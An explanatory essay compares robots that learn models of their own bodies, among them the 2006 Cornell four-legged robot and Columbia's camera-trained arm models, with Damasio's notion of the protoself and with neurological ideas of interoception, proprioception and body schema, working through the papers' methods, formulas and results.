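# Robots that learn a model of their own body, compared with Damasio's protoself

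## Two ways of representing one's own body

Some robots learn a model of their own body from sensor data. This body self-model predicts the robot's layout, shape or movement, and the robot uses it to plan its actions and, in some cases, to keep working after damage. Antonio Damasio, a neuroscientist at the University of Southern California, has long argued that the human self rests on a representation of the body. He calls the lowest layer of the self the protoself, a set of neural maps that represent the relatively stable aspects of the organism and that the brain renews from moment to moment. The self-model and the protoself both represent a body, but they may represent different properties of it.

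In *Full-Body Visual Self-Modeling of Robot Morphologies*, Chen, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2021) set up five depth cameras around a small robot arm, four at the sides and one above, and had the arm move at random. They recorded nearly 8,000 poses, each a set of joint angles paired with the shape the cameras recorded, and trained a neural network on the pairs. Given joint angles and a point in space, the network estimates how far the point is from the arm's surface, so zero means the point is on the surface. After training, the network doesn't need the cameras. Planning software can use it to predict where the whole arm would be in poses the arm has never taken, and so choose a movement that touches a target and avoids an obstacle.

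The human brain depends on glucose and begins to malfunction when blood glucose drops below 54 mg/dl (Amiel and Zelaya, 2026, *Unconscious uncoupling*). Very low levels cause confusion, seizure and coma. In a healthy person, particular brain regions detect the fall early and trigger a defence. The liver releases stored glucose and makes more, other tissues take up less, blood flow to the brain rises, and the person looks for food.

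Both systems carry information about their own body, but the information barely overlaps. The arm's network has no information about its power supply or the heat in its motors, and the glucose-sensing cells have none about where the animal's legs are. A glucose level of 40 mg/dl is bad for the animal whatever it is doing, because homeostasis, the regulation that keeps a living body's internal variables within the range compatible with life, has started to fail, whereas an elbow bent at 40 degrees is neither good nor bad until somebody gives the arm a task. How good or bad a state is for the organism in it is called valence, which is very important in Damasio's theory.

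Being affected by low glucose is different from representing it, and *Brain nutrient sensing* (Blouet and Schwartz, 2025) makes a similar distinction. When fuel runs short, circuits throughout the brain use less energy (visual circuits, for instance, use less at their synapses). The paper does not count this as nutrient sensing, a term it reserves for specialised cells that use glucose as a signal of how much fuel the whole body has, and whose output helps to restore the glucose level. Some of these cells also track how fast the level is changing. In rats, a slow fall activates a pathway from the hindbrain that triggers a hormonal defence, while a rapid fall does not. The equivalent distinction in a robot would be between a motor that slows down as the battery drains and a circuit that measures the battery's charge and changes what the robot does.

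Whether even this counts as a "representation" depends on how strictly the word is defined. In *Body models in humans, animals, and robots* (2020), the roboticist Matej Hoffmann favours a strong sense, taken from Barbara Webb, in which a representation stands in for the body so that a system can work with it even when it cannot use or sense the body directly. The robot arm's network fits this definition well, since its whole purpose is to provide information about poses the arm is not in. Glucose sensing fits less well because it mostly concerns the present, although signals from the gut do let the brain prepare for nutrients that have yet to reach the blood. Damasio's usage is looser. In *Self Comes to Mind* (2010), he treats "image", "map" and "neural pattern" as near-synonyms. The looser sense is fairer for a comparison with his theory, because the strict one could exclude much of what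 he means by a map before considering what it maps.

### Sensing the interior, the limbs and the outside world

The usual terms for these differences go back to the physiologist Charles Sherrington, who in 1906 classified sense receptors by their location in the body. *On the Origin of Interoception* (Ceunen, Vlaeyen and Van Diest, 2016) traces the later history of his terms.

Interoception is the sensing of the body's interior, including the viscera, blood chemistry, temperature and energy supply. An animal's brain, for example, detects falling glucose. The closest equivalent in a robot is a reading of battery charge or motor temperature, though how close depends on what the robot does with the reading. Sherrington limited the interoceptive to the viscera and grouped temperature and pain with the outward-facing senses, but many later writers count both as interoceptive. Some now use "interoception"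 for any experience of the state of one's body, whatever information the brain builds it from. Ceunen and colleagues recommend this inclusive sense, and it may well be the right one for research on symptoms or emotion. It is a poor choice for robots, because a definition that requires experience would deny interoception to any machine without experience, however thoroughly the machine monitored its insides.

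Proprioception is the sense of the position and movement of one's own limbs and trunk. A person relies on it to touch an earlobe in the dark. Robots get the same kind of information chiefly from sensors that measure the angle of each joint. A tilt sensor, which measures how far the trunk leans, is also proprioceptive. More recent accounts treat proprioception as more than a muscle sense. *Clarifying Proprioceptive Training*, a review of the field, describes a system that builds an internal model of the body and updates it by combining signals from the limbs with the brain's motor commands.

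Exteroception is sensing the outside world, for example with eyes, ears or cameras. It can also include sensing one's own body, as when a monkey watches its hand close on a fruit. The five depth cameras around the robot arm are a rather pure case, because they were separate from the arm and recorded it from the outside.

"Exteroceptive" is therefore the wrong name for robot self-models as a class. The arm's network learned from camera images, which are exteroceptive, but it also needed joint angles during training and runs on joint angles alone afterwards. A well-known four-legged robot from 2006 inferred its own layout without camera images, by comparing its tilt and a few other sensor readings with those of simulated bodies. *Sensorimotor representation learning for an "active self" in robots* (2020) surveys such models and sorts them by the senses they use, with table entries for proprioception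 with touch, proprioception with vision, all three together, and proprioception alone.

Current work still often mixes the two ways, for a practical reason. Chen and Tan (2026) point out in *Analytic Robot Self-Model* that a model can reproduce images of a robot well and still get its kinematics (the relation between its joint positions and where its parts are in space) wrong. They therefore combined images and joint readings with a few measured positions of the arm's tip, which fix the axis about which each joint turns. On a real six-joint arm, their model's median error in predicting the tip's position was 6.4 mm. The arm's nominal model had a median error of 11.7 mm even after calibration.

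These robots all model the same aspect of the body, though they may use different sensors. A robot can learn the length of its forearm from cameras, joint sensors or skin. None of the models just described concerns the body's internal condition.

### Body schema and body image

Neurologists had names for the representation of bodily shape and posture long before roboticists needed one. Vallar (2024) reviews the history in *Body schema and body image as internal representations of the body*. The French physician Pierre Bonnier introduced the term *schéma* in 1905 for a spatial representation of the body's size, shape and position. He contrasted it with an older idea, coenesthesia, the general feeling of having and inhabiting a body that arises from its many organs, and he thought the spatial notion was more important. Ceunen and colleagues count coenesthesia among the earlier labels for what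 is now called interoception in the broad sense, so the distinction between representing the body in space and feeling it from within is well over a century old.

In 1911 the British neurologists Henry Head and Gordon Holmes described a postural schema, a standing model against which the brain measures every change of position. They thought it could extend beyond the skin, even to the feather in a woman's hat. They also proposed a separate schema for the body's surface and supported the distinction with evidence from patients. One man could always identify where on his hand he had been touched but could not tell where the hand was.

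For much of the following century, writers used "body schema" and "body image" interchangeably. They now usually distinguish the two by use. A body schema is a working representation of the body's parts, posture and reach, which guides movement. A body image is the body as its owner perceives it or thinks about it, including how large it seems and what the owner feels about it. *The dynamic bodily self across lifespan*, a recent review, adds that the image is more accessible to consciousness than the schema. The distinction is useful but imprecise. Hoffmann notes that body image has no agreed positive definition and tends to mean whatever is left after excluding the representations used for action.

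Robot self-models have features of both a body schema and a body image. Robots use them to guide movement, as people use a body schema, and the robotics literature generally calls them body schemas. But the standard engineered model is explicit and geometrically exact, and each number in it corresponds to a definite length or angle. In this respect, Hoffmann argues, it is closer to a body image than to the implicit and somewhat distorted schema that guides a human reach. Models that a neural network learns are less explicit, because no single weight represents the forearm.

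Hoffmann also distinguishes long-term from short-term body representations, and this distinction is easier to apply. A long-term representation covers what the body is usually like, such as the length of its limbs, while a short-term one covers its current state, such as its posture. In the robot arm, the trained network holds the long-term part and the joint sensors supply the short-term part. A glucose reading is entirely short-term, although the range it must stay within is long-term.

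### Damasio's three layers and the question they raise

Damasio describes the self as built in stages, in passages quoted by Tougaw (2013) in the course sheet *Antonio Damasio, The Feeling of What Happens & Self Comes to Mind*. The protoself comes first and gives rise to elementary feelings of being alive. The core self arises when the brain represents an object together with the change that the object causes in the protoself, such as a sudden noise and the jolt that goes with it. The autobiographical self extends the core self through time, using memories and anticipated events.

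A robot's learned model of its shape and movement might match the protoself, part of it, one of the higher layers, or nothing in Damasio's theory.

Damasio's account of the self includes both the body's interior and its muscles and skeleton. In *Does Consciousness Require a Body?* (Nautilus, 2026), an interview about his latest book, he traces consciousness to the brain's imagery of the body's interior. *I Feel, Therefore I Am* (Nautilus), an excerpt from his 2021 book *Feeling & Knowing*, describes the self as animated by the state of the organism and anchored in its "body frame", by which he means the muscles and skeleton. A robot's model of its links and joints represents something very like a body frame. Damasio and roboticists therefore can't be separated simply by saying that he studies the interior and they study the exterior, but whether this similarity amounts to even a partial match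 depends on the criteria used.

### Content, role and physical process

Two representations can be alike in content (what they map), role (what the system uses the map for) or physical process (how the material of the body or machine produces the mapping). They can be alike in one of these respects and differ in another, as the example of a medical device illustrates.

Some people with type 1 diabetes wear a sensor under the skin that measures glucose continuously and controls a small insulin pump. The device is close to the brain's glucose-sensing cells in content, although it samples the fluid between cells rather than the blood. Its role overlaps with theirs because both help keep glucose within a safe range, but the device cannot make its wearer hungry and still needs the wearer's help. Its physical process has nothing in common with theirs.

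About a quarter of people with type 1 diabetes have impaired awareness of low blood sugar. They feel its onset weakly or not at all, and their hormonal defences also come late. The devices reduce the time that people spend at low glucose, which ought to restore awareness. Yet around 30% of users have the impairment, about the same share as among people who inject insulin by hand or use ordinary pumps. Amiel and Zelaya conjecture that the information from the device does not fully replace the neural messages. The evidence shows that measuring the right variable is not sufficient for feeling it, but does not show whether the shortfall lies in role or in physical process.

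Content is the simplest of the three to check in robots. One can compare what the model predicts (limb lengths, joint axes, occupied space, tilt) with what Damasio says the protoself maps.

Comparing roles takes more care, because the same body map can serve several purposes. *A conceptual framework on body representations and their relevance for mental disorders* classifies body representations by their function, such as executing a movement, estimating a size or answering a question about one's body. A robot's model serves movement. The protoself, on Damasio's account, gives the organism a continuous sense of how its life is going and a reference point for everything it perceives. A robot's model could therefore represent the same body frame as the protoself but serve a quite different purpose.

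Physical process, the most demanding of the three, matters to Damasio because molecules from the body can act directly on interoceptive neurons. Most of these neurons lack myelin, the fatty sheath that insulates other nerve fibres, and in places no barrier separates them from the bloodstream. He therefore calls interoception a hybrid process rather than a plain perceptual representation of the body inside the nervous system. A thermometer that sends a number down a wire would not qualify, and neither would any sensor in the robots described so far.

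The anatomy alone does not show that this mingling matters. Someone who thinks a mind consists in the right organisation of information can accept every fact about myelin and still reply that a well-placed sensor would do the same job. Damasio himself, when asked in the 2026 interview whether a body could make an AI vulnerable enough for consciousness, said that it could develop consciousness, though not like ours, and added that robots know neither hunger nor thirst.

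Damasio's argument from anatomy also applies unevenly across the body. The fibres that carry signals about muscle length and joint position are among the most heavily myelinated in the nervous system, and work much more like insulated cables than unmyelinated fibres do. If a robot fails the test of physical process for the body frame, the reason cannot be that it lacks unmyelinated fibres and a leaky barrier.

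## Inferring a body plan from movement and tilt

The four-legged robot that worked out its layout without camera images came from Cornell University. Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson described it in *Science* in November 2006. It had a box-shaped trunk with a two-part leg on each of its four sides, and looked rather like a starfish when its legs were spread. Each of its eight joints, a hip and a knee per leg, had a motor and an angle sensor. Two more sensors measured how far the trunk tilted.

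Engineers usually write a robot's body model by hand, and the model becomes wrong as soon as a part breaks off. Most conventional robots would then stop working, Christoph Adami of the Keck Graduate Institute noted in a commentary that Peter Weiss reported for *Science News*. A robot could instead look for a new way to walk by trial and error, but that takes hundreds or thousands of physical attempts. Bongard, who had planetary rovers in mind, explained in Scientific American's *Resilient Robot Hobbles Along, Even if Injured* that a damaged rover trying so many movements might damage itself further or fall off a cliff.

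The Cornell method moves most of the trial and error into simulation:

1. The robot performs a random movement lasting about five seconds, and the software records the tilt of the trunk.
2. A search program produces 15 candidate bodies. Each is a simulated robot that should tilt in roughly the same way when it receives the same motor commands.
3. A second search looks for the movement on which the 15 candidates disagree most about the resulting tilt.
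4. The physical robot performs that movement, and the first search revises the candidates to fit all the readings so far.
5. After 16 cycles, the software takes the most accurate candidate and uses it to devise a way of moving forward, entirely in simulation. The robot then carries out the result.

If the readings later stop matching the model, the cycle starts again from the best model so far. An external signal can also restart it, so the robot doesn't have to detect the damage itself. The researchers left 20 minutes between movements, so a run with about 80 seconds of motion took about five hours.

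Bongard and Lipson had proposed the general idea a year earlier, in *Nonlinear System Identification Using Coevolution of Models and Tests* (2005), as a way to work out the structure of many kinds of hidden system from very few experiments. One population of candidate models evolves to fit the data, while a second population, of tests, evolves to extract new information about the hidden system, which in the robot's case was its own body.

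### Candidate bodies and their errors

A companion paper, *Automated Synthesis of Body Schema using Multiple Sensor Modalities* (Bongard, Zykov and Lipson, 2006), explains how a table of numbers can describe a body. The table has eight rows, one for each leg part, and four columns. In order, the numbers in a row set which earlier part this one attaches to, which side it attaches to, how the hinge between them turns, and the part's length, between 1 and 20 cm. Different numbers can describe a starfish, a chain of eight segments or a lopsided tree. A physics simulator calculates how each body would come to rest after a given set of commands.

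The search then compares the simulated readings with the real ones. In the companion experiment, where the robot held still poses, the error for one pose was

e = v + (foot-contact mismatches) + (tilt mismatches in degrees) + 10 × (mismatch in the belly's height in metres),

where v is any speed the simulated body still has when it should have come to rest. After several poses, a candidate's score was its worst single error, e = max{e₁, e₂, … eₙ}, so a body that fitted four poses well and the fifth badly scored badly. The program kept the better candidates, varied them and tested them again. Bongard described the process to Scientific American as "a rough analogue of natural selection".

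### Why disagreement makes an action informative

Suppose a much simpler robot, with a thin trunk 14 cm wide and one straight leg hinged at each side, is lying spread out on the floor. Two candidate bodies fit everything recorded so far. Body A has two 22 cm legs, while body B has a 22 cm right leg and a 10 cm left leg. The robot can either raise its left leg or press it down, by 30 degrees in each case.

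Raising the leg leaves the trunk flat on the floor however long the leg is. Both candidates predict a tilt of zero, and a reading of zero fits them equally well. Pressing the leg down props up the left side of the trunk, while the tip of the right leg stays on the floor. For a left leg of length L, simple geometry gives the tilt t:

tan t = L sin 30° / (36 + L cos 30°),

where 36 cm is the width of the trunk plus the length of the right leg. Body A predicts a tilt of 11.3 degrees and body B predicts 6.4. A reading of 11 degrees would fit A well and B badly.

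Bayes' rule shows how much the robot would learn from a reading. The odds on A against B after the reading equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the reading if A is right divided by its probability if B is right. When both candidates predict the same thing, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. Suppose the tilt sensor's errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 degrees. A reading of 11 degrees after the downward press is about 14 times as probable under A as under B, so even odds become 14 to 1.

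The Cornell software scored candidates by their errors, rather than calculating probabilities of this kind, and looked for actions that made their predictions diverge. This tends to favour the same actions as the probability calculation would, because the likelihood ratio is usually further from 1 when the gap between two predictions is large compared with the sensor's noise.

Disagreement among the candidates cannot reveal an error they all share. If the trunk leaned by 5 degrees when the toy robot raised its left leg, A and B would both be wrong. Raising the leg would then be very useful, but the robot would have no reason to choose it, because A and B agree about the result. A shared error is less likely with 15 candidates than with two, but it is still possible because all 15 come from the same kind of search and fit the same data.

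To check whether agreement among the candidates was a sign of accuracy, the researchers compared the disagreement among the final candidates with the model's true error across 30 runs on the intact robot. The Spearman rank correlation was 0.425 (P < 0.02). The software can measure the disagreement but not the true error, so even an imperfect link between them is useful. This link is quite imperfect, since the square of 0.425 is 0.18, which means that disagreement accounts for less than a fifth of the variation in how the runs rank by error.

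### Results before and after damage

The researchers compared their method with two baselines that used the same number of physical actions and about as much computing. In the first, the robot performed 16 random actions and the software did all its modelling afterwards. In the second, acting and modelling alternated as in the full method, but the actions were random. Bongard (2008), in *Investigations at the interface of morphology, evolution and cognition*, called the first baseline batch testing, the second random testing and the full method intelligent testing.

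In the damage experiment, the robot lost the lower part of one leg, leaving 9.7 cm. All three methods then started from the best model of the intact body that intelligent testing had produced. Values after ± are standard deviations.

| | Batch testing | Random testing | Intelligent testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Intact robot** | | | |
| Runs | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Physical actions per run | 16 | 16 | 16 |
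| Mean number of simulated model tests | 262,080 ± 13,859 | 246,893 ± 17,469 | 262,024 ± 13,851 |
| Runs with the correct topology | 7 (23.3%) | 8 (26.7%) | 13 (43.3%) |
| Mean model error | 9.62 ± 1.47 cm | 9.70 ± 1.45 cm | 7.31 ± 1.22 cm |
| **Damaged robot** | | | |
| Runs | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Physical actions per run | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Mean number of simulated model tests | 292,430 ± 44,375 | 278,140 ± 37,576 | 296,000 ± 22,351 |
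| Mean error in the length of the damaged leg | 5.60 ± 2.98 cm | 4.55 ± 3.22 cm | 2.17 ± 0.55 cm |

"Topology" here means which part attaches to which, and where. The improvement came from choosing the actions rather than picking them at random. Alternating between action and modelling helped little in itself, since random testing did hardly better than batch testing on the intact robot.

The evidence for that improvement is stronger in some rows than in others. The gap between thirteen correct topologies and seven could be due to chance, since an exact test on the two counts gives a p-value of about 0.17. The differences in model error are much larger relative to the spread between runs. After damage, the error from intelligent testing also varied far less between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.55 cm compared with about 3 cm for the baselines. Its average error of 2.17 cm was still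 more than a fifth of the length of the remaining part of the leg.

Even with the best method, 17 of the 30 runs ended with the wrong topology. In Scientific American's *Automaton, Know Thyself*, Lipson described this as the robot spontaneously developing "phantom limb" syndrome, with arms and legs in places where it had none. A wrong candidate model that happens to fit the tilt readings is enough to explain this. A person with a phantom limb feels a limb that is missing, but nothing in the experiment suggests that the robot felt anything.

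To produce a gait, the researchers picked the run whose candidates agreed most and took its best model, which had the right topology. They searched for forward movement in simulation 30 times, from different random starting points, and had the real robot perform all 30 results. As a control, it also performed 30 random behaviours. The optimised behaviours showed a clear forward trend and the random ones did not, although the real distances did not quite match the predictions. The researchers attributed the mismatch mostly to friction and to symmetrical postures from which the body could tip either way, both hard to predict. The intact robot threw its body forward somewhat like an inchworm, and after losing part of a leg it hobbled.

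Each run needed only 16 physical actions, but the method looks less efficient when all the runs are counted. The researchers selected the model used to produce the gait from 30 runs, which took 480 actions in total. The robot's own software could have applied their selection criterion, but a robot with time for only one run would more likely than not have got its topology wrong.

### What the robot sensed and what its designers supplied

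The joint sensors only verified that each joint had reached the angle the software had commanded. The simulations took the commanded angles as inputs, and the orientation of the trunk was the only measurement that the candidate bodies had to reproduce.

The self-model therefore depended on a signal like the one from the vestibular organs of the human inner ear, which respond to the head's movement and to its orientation relative to gravity. The robot's tilt signal is also proprioceptive, not visual.

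Tilt contains information about limbs because the way a body leans depends on what is propping it up. To test how much tilt contributes, Bongard and colleagues ran a companion experiment in which the search had to find only the lengths of the legs. They ran it 30 times with each combination of three kinds of reading (tilt, foot contact and the height of the belly above the ground). The combinations that included tilt gave more accurate lengths than those that did not, and tilt alone was enough for a good average. Adding the height reading made the four estimated lengths more nearly equal, as they were on the real robot.

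Tilt in a still pose can't reveal absolute size. If every length in the toy example doubles, the predicted tilt stays the same. The companion experiment avoided this problem by giving the software the trunk's dimensions, which set the scale for the legs. Even then, with the knees locked and nine random poses, only one run in ten found all 12 details of how the legs were attached. That rate isn't comparable with the 43.3% in *Science*, because the experiments differed in the robot, the sensor data and the choice of actions.

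The designers also gave the software a list of the robot's motors and other parts, but no information about their arrangement, Lipson told Scientific American. The possible bodies were all the flat arrangements of eight limbs, and Bongard told Weiss that there were about 100,000 of them. So the robot selected one arrangement from a set that people had defined. It did not discover that it had eight limbs, or that it was made of rigid parts joined by hinges.

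After the damage, the set of possible models was much smaller, because the software kept the topology it had already inferred and could change only the sizes of the limbs. This suited a leg that had lost its lower half. No available model would have been correct for a leg that had been knocked sideways or a motor that had jammed, and the nearest fit might have been a leg of the wrong length.

The physics was also built in, and the gait depended on it. No sensor measured how far the robot travelled, but the simulator could predict the distance from a model of the body because it already contained gravity, contact and motion. This was one reason the researchers used an explicit simulation instead of a neural network, although they considered a neural network more biologically plausible. A network trained to predict orientation would not have predicted forward distance, so they could not have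 used it to reward gaits that moved the robot forward. They also wanted to be able to check a model by looking at it.

The designers also chose the goal of moving forward. The model represents a broken leg as a leg with a smaller length value. As with the robot arm's bent elbow, the damage was bad only relative to a task, because the old gait no longer carried the robot as far as its designers wanted.

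### Claims about animals and dreams

"Resilient Machines Through Continuous Self-Modeling" says organisms are unlikely to maintain explicit models like the robot's. But it argues that higher animals need predictive models of some kind, because biological senses are often too slow to guide rapid and complex movement. It suggests that the robot's method might help explain how brains create and update such models, which signals they use, what form the models take and whether brains benefit from having several in competition. The *Science* paper also suggests that directed exploration of one's own body may play a critical role in achieving higher levels of machine cognition.

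The experiment supports only part of this. It shows that competing models and well-chosen actions can recover a body plan from very little data, so it is reasonable to hypothesize that animals use them too. But the experiment includes no animal data, so it cannot show that brains work this way. Lipson suggested more modestly to Weiss that cognitive scientists might use such a robot to investigate whether people and other animals use abstract representations of their bodies at all.

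Adami's basic argument in "What Do Robots Dream Of?", a commentary summarised in Conscious Robots' *What do robots dream of?*, was that robots may adapt better if they create and update models of their own structure. He also compared the robot's internal modelling with dreaming, and proposed extending it from the body to the surroundings. In a passage quoted in Live Science's *Robots Might Benefit from Sleep, Too*, he imagines a robot that explores a landscape by day and gets stuck at an obstacle. At night it replays its actions, infers a model of the terrain and tries out ways past the obstacle, so it can start the next morning with a new plan.

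The engineering half of this proposal was feasible. Bongard (2007), in *Reconstructing Environments from Robot Exploration*, had a simulated wheeled robot drive a virtual copy of itself across candidate terrains. A search then adjusted the terrains until the copy's sensor readings were close to those from the target terrain.

R. Conduit objected to the comparison with human dreams in a letter to *Science*, which Bownds (2007) reproduces in part in *Robot Dreams*. Conduit accepted that sleep improves performance on motor and visual tasks, but pointed out that dreams mix distorted images from many times and places rather than simply replaying the day. To dream this way, a robot would need an algorithm that scrambled and recombined its memories. Conduit asked how replay without such an algorithm could improve on repeated trials in the real environment.

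Lipson, Zykov and Bongard replied that their robot, too, had done more than replay its experiences. It had devised brief new actions for which its models predicted different results, and many of these actions, like many of the intermediate models, were very contorted. They suggested that dreams might likewise be brief and mangled because they serve to challenge competing models in the brain. They acknowledged that the robot's algorithms might have little or no direct relation to human minds, but thought hypotheses about humans could be easier to test in robots.

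Their answer deals with Conduit's point about replay but has its own difficulty. The robot gained new information about its body only when it physically performed a contorted action and its tilt sensors registered the result, not when it devised the action. A sleeping person mostly lies still, so a dreamed movement has no such result to check against. Dreaming could at most correspond to the search for a good test, which the sleeper would have to carry out after waking.

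## Learning body shape and movement from camera images

The Cornell researchers decided against a neural network partly because a network predicts only what it has learned to predict. Lipson's later group at Columbia University did use networks, and its self-models differ mainly in what the network predicts and which sensors supply the training data.

Robert Kwiatkowski and Lipson published the first of them, *Task-Agnostic Self-Modeling Machines*, in *Science Robotics* in January 2019. They moved a four-joint arm through about 1,000 random trajectories of 100 points each and used the records to train a forward model, a network that predicts where a movement will take the arm's gripper (its end effector). After less than 35 hours of training, the model agreed with the physical arm to within about 4 cm, according to the university's announcement, *A Step Closer to Self-Aware Machines* (Evarts,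 2019).

The arm then had to pick up objects from set places on the ground and drop them into a container. It succeeded in every attempt when it could recalibrate its position between steps, but in only 44% of attempts when it had to carry out the whole movement from the model's predictions alone. The perfect score therefore depended heavily on feedback.

Evarts writes that the robot initially did not know whether it was a spider, a snake or an arm. A model that predicts only the gripper's position still doesn't contain the robot's shape after training. It can't predict that the elbow will hit a shelf while the gripper passes safely above it.

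### Which points in space the body occupies

Chen and colleagues avoided having to choose a body part in advance, because their network gives the distance from the arm's surface to any point in space:

s = F(C(X), K(A))

Here X is the point's three coordinates, A is the arm's four joint angles and s is the signed distance. The body occupies X if s is zero or negative. C and K are small networks that process the point and the joint angles separately, and F is a third network that combines their outputs. The three networks together take up 1.1 MB.

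In a made-up example, a robot's upper arm stands upright and is 20 cm long, so the elbow is 20 cm above the base. The forearm is a tube 20 cm long with a radius of 3 cm, and it points straight forward. A point 12 cm in front of the base and 26 cm up is 6 cm above the forearm's centre line. An accurate network queried at that point would output s = 6 − 3 = 3 cm, which means the point is free.

Now keep the same point but change the elbow angle so that the forearm slopes upward at 30 degrees. The distance from the point to the centre line becomes

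12 sin 30° − 6 cos 30° = 0.8 cm,

so s = 0.8 − 3 = −2.2 cm, and the forearm would occupy the point. At a slope of 13.6 degrees, s is zero and the forearm just touches it.

This calculation uses the arm's lengths and radius. The real network has no such numbers and must approximate the same function from examples, which came from the five depth cameras. Software merged their images into a cloud of points on the arm's surface and worked out which way the surface faced at each point (its normal). Nobody measured how far the arm was from points in the empty space around it. The training loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, fills in those distances:

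L = ∫_Ω | |∇s| − 1 | + ∫_Ω₀ ( |s| + 1 − ∇s·n ) + ∫_Ω∖Ω₀ exp(−α|s|)

Ω is the whole space, Ω₀ is the arm's surface, n is the normal and α is a constant. The gradient ∇s gives the direction in which s increases fastest and how fast it increases in that direction.

- The first term makes s change by one centimetre for every centimetre moved directly away from the surface, as a true distance does.
- The second makes s zero on the surface and makes it increase straight outwards. If the network outputs 0.5 at a surface point, and its gradient has length 1 but leans 60 degrees away from the normal, this term is 0.5 + 1 − cos 60° = 1.
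- The third penalises values near zero anywhere off the surface, so that the network doesn't put surfaces in empty air.

Each pose took about 8 seconds to record on the real arm, so recording all 7,888 took roughly 17.5 hours. Training took about another day on one graphics processor.

Chen and colleagues report that the model is accurate to about 1% of the workspace, or about a centimetre in a workspace one metre across. They measured error with the Chamfer distance, which averages the distances from points on the predicted surface to the nearest points on the recorded one, and vice versa. For the real arm, the recorded surface came from the same five cameras and was very noisy, so some of the measured error may come from the recording. The average can also be low even when a small part of the arm has a large error. The network was more accurate than a baseline that looked up the training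 pose with the closest joint angles, which is good evidence that it had done more than memorize the training poses.

### Planning with the shape model

Because s varies smoothly with the joint angles, software can calculate which way to turn each joint to bring the arm's surface to a target. In the toy example, s starts at 3 cm and initially falls by 0.21 cm for each degree the forearm rises. Dividing 3 by 0.21 gives an estimated rise of 14.3 degrees, close to the exact answer of 13.6. The real planner started from thousands of sets of joint angles at once and took 500 steps. It needed about three seconds to find a posture in which some part of the arm touched a 4 cm ball.

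Touching the ball with the end effector is harder because the shape model doesn't mark which part of the surface is the end effector. Chen and colleagues left the trained joint-angle network K unchanged and added two layers that predict the end effector's position. The error was about 0.5 cm, compared with 1.3 cm for an identical network trained from scratch. K had evidently learned something about how the joints move the arm while learning the arm's shape.

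In the hardest task, a 20 cm cube was in the way. A standard planning program grew a branching tree of postures from the starting position and used the self-model to reject any that would hit the cube. In simulation, it produced paths for 95 of 100 tasks, and the arm followed 92 of them without a collision. The researchers also showed examples of all three tasks on the physical arm.

The published collision rule looks unsafe for large obstacles. It sums s over points sampled on the obstacle and reports a collision if the total is at or below a small threshold. Suppose one sampled point is 1 cm inside the arm and nine others are 10 cm outside it. The total is 89 cm, so the rule reports no collision. Using the smallest s instead of the sum would avoid this problem.

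### Shape from one camera's silhouettes

In *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves*, Hu, Lin and Lipson (2023) replaced the five calibrated depth cameras with one ordinary colour camera. They fixed it a metre away from a four-joint arm 44 cm tall. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the work in 2025.

The software reduces each camera frame to a silhouette of 100 × 100 pixels and pairs it with the joint angles. A silhouette doesn't record depth, but it rules out many shapes. If a pixel shows background, no part of the arm lies along the line of sight through that pixel. Silhouettes from enough directions narrow the possibilities to roughly the space the arm fills, apart from hollows that never show in the outline.

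Since the camera doesn't move, the arm has to provide the different directions. Its first joint swivels the whole arm and its second tilts it. Swivelling the arm 30 degrees one way produces the same silhouette as moving the camera 30 degrees around it the other way. The software therefore converts each point X into the coordinates of an arm whose first two joints stay still:

X′ = (R_pitch R_yaw)⁻¹ X,

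where R_yaw and R_pitch are the rotations of the first and second joints. The network takes X′ and the other two joint angles. It outputs a density d, which is above zero where the arm fills the point, and a visibility v, which is zero where the camera's view of the point is blocked. To predict a pixel, the software samples 64 points along the line of sight and adds up the products:

pixel = Σ dₖvₖ

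Suppose the line passes through the arm at three of the 64 points. All three have a density of 1, but only the nearest is visible, so the pixel's value is 1×1 + 1×0 + 1×0 = 1 and it belongs to the silhouette. Training reduces the mean squared difference between predicted and recorded silhouettes.

Training often failed at first because most of each image is background, so the network could get a fairly low error by predicting no robot at all. The researchers restarted any run that got stuck this way, and for the first 200 iterations they trained only on the central quarter of the image.

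The designers built in the rotations of the arm's first two joints and aimed the camera at the point where their axes meet, so the network has to learn only what the last two joints do. The abstract's claim that the method needs no advance knowledge of the arm's kinematics is therefore an overstatement.

Hu and colleagues also trained a version of the model on images of the arm's blue tip alone. The physical arm used this version to follow a spiral path in three dimensions and move around obstacles. But they could not measure the real arm's shape directly, so they measured the model's accuracy only on silhouettes, using 2,000 unseen poses, and they acknowledge this as a limitation.

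Image quality can be a poor guide to how accurately a model predicts a robot's movement, as a comparison by Chen and Tan shows. They built two models of a simulated seven-joint arm that differed only in their joint axes, which came from images in one model and from measured positions of the arm's tip in the other. The two models produced images of similar quality (0.55 dB apart on a standard scale), but the mean error in predicting the tip's position was 34.19 mm with the axes from images and 2.49 mm with the axes from measured positions. Switching the background from white to black reversed which model had the better image score.

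The planner could not detect the difference either. With each model, it found joint angles that put the predicted tip about 0.03 mm from the target. When the simulated arm carried out those commands, it missed by 7.6 mm with the image-based axes and by 2.3 mm with the measured ones. A low silhouette error is therefore weak evidence that the kinematics are right. Hu and colleagues' model may still have good kinematics, and the spiral suggests that it is at least usable.

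The silhouettes also depended on a painted robot and a plain background. *Robust Visual Embodiment* (2025) tried the method on a 3D-printed robot in cluttered and noisy scenes, with an added step that cleans up the images and separates the robot from its surroundings.

### Finding the robot's body among others

When other bodies are moving in the scene, the software must first work out which one is the robot. In *Proprioceptive-visual correspondence enables self-other distinction in humanoid robots*, a separate group, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), did this for a humanoid with 29 joints, using one external colour camera.

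Standard software outlines the bodies in each frame. A network then compares each outline with the robot's joint angles and heading, and picks the best match. The network learns from timing, so nobody has to label the correct outline during training. The robot's current joint angles should match one of the outlines in the current frame but probably none in a frame from another moment.

The network picked the right body in 99.69% of test frames that also contained a person, and in 99.50% of simulated frames with two identical robots. GPT-5.5, a general-purpose model given the same scenes and joint angles, scored 43.05% and 61.67%, where guessing would give 50%. The method would presumably fail if a second robot exactly copied the first one's posture and heading, because it has no other way to tell them apart.

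The researchers then use the chosen outlines to train an occupancy model much like the one for the small arm. Wrong outlines make this model less accurate. When all the outlines were correct, the overlap between predicted and true silhouettes was 0.902 on a scale from 0 to 1. It fell to 0.867 when they replaced a tenth of the outlines with those of the other body, and to 0.107 when they replaced half.

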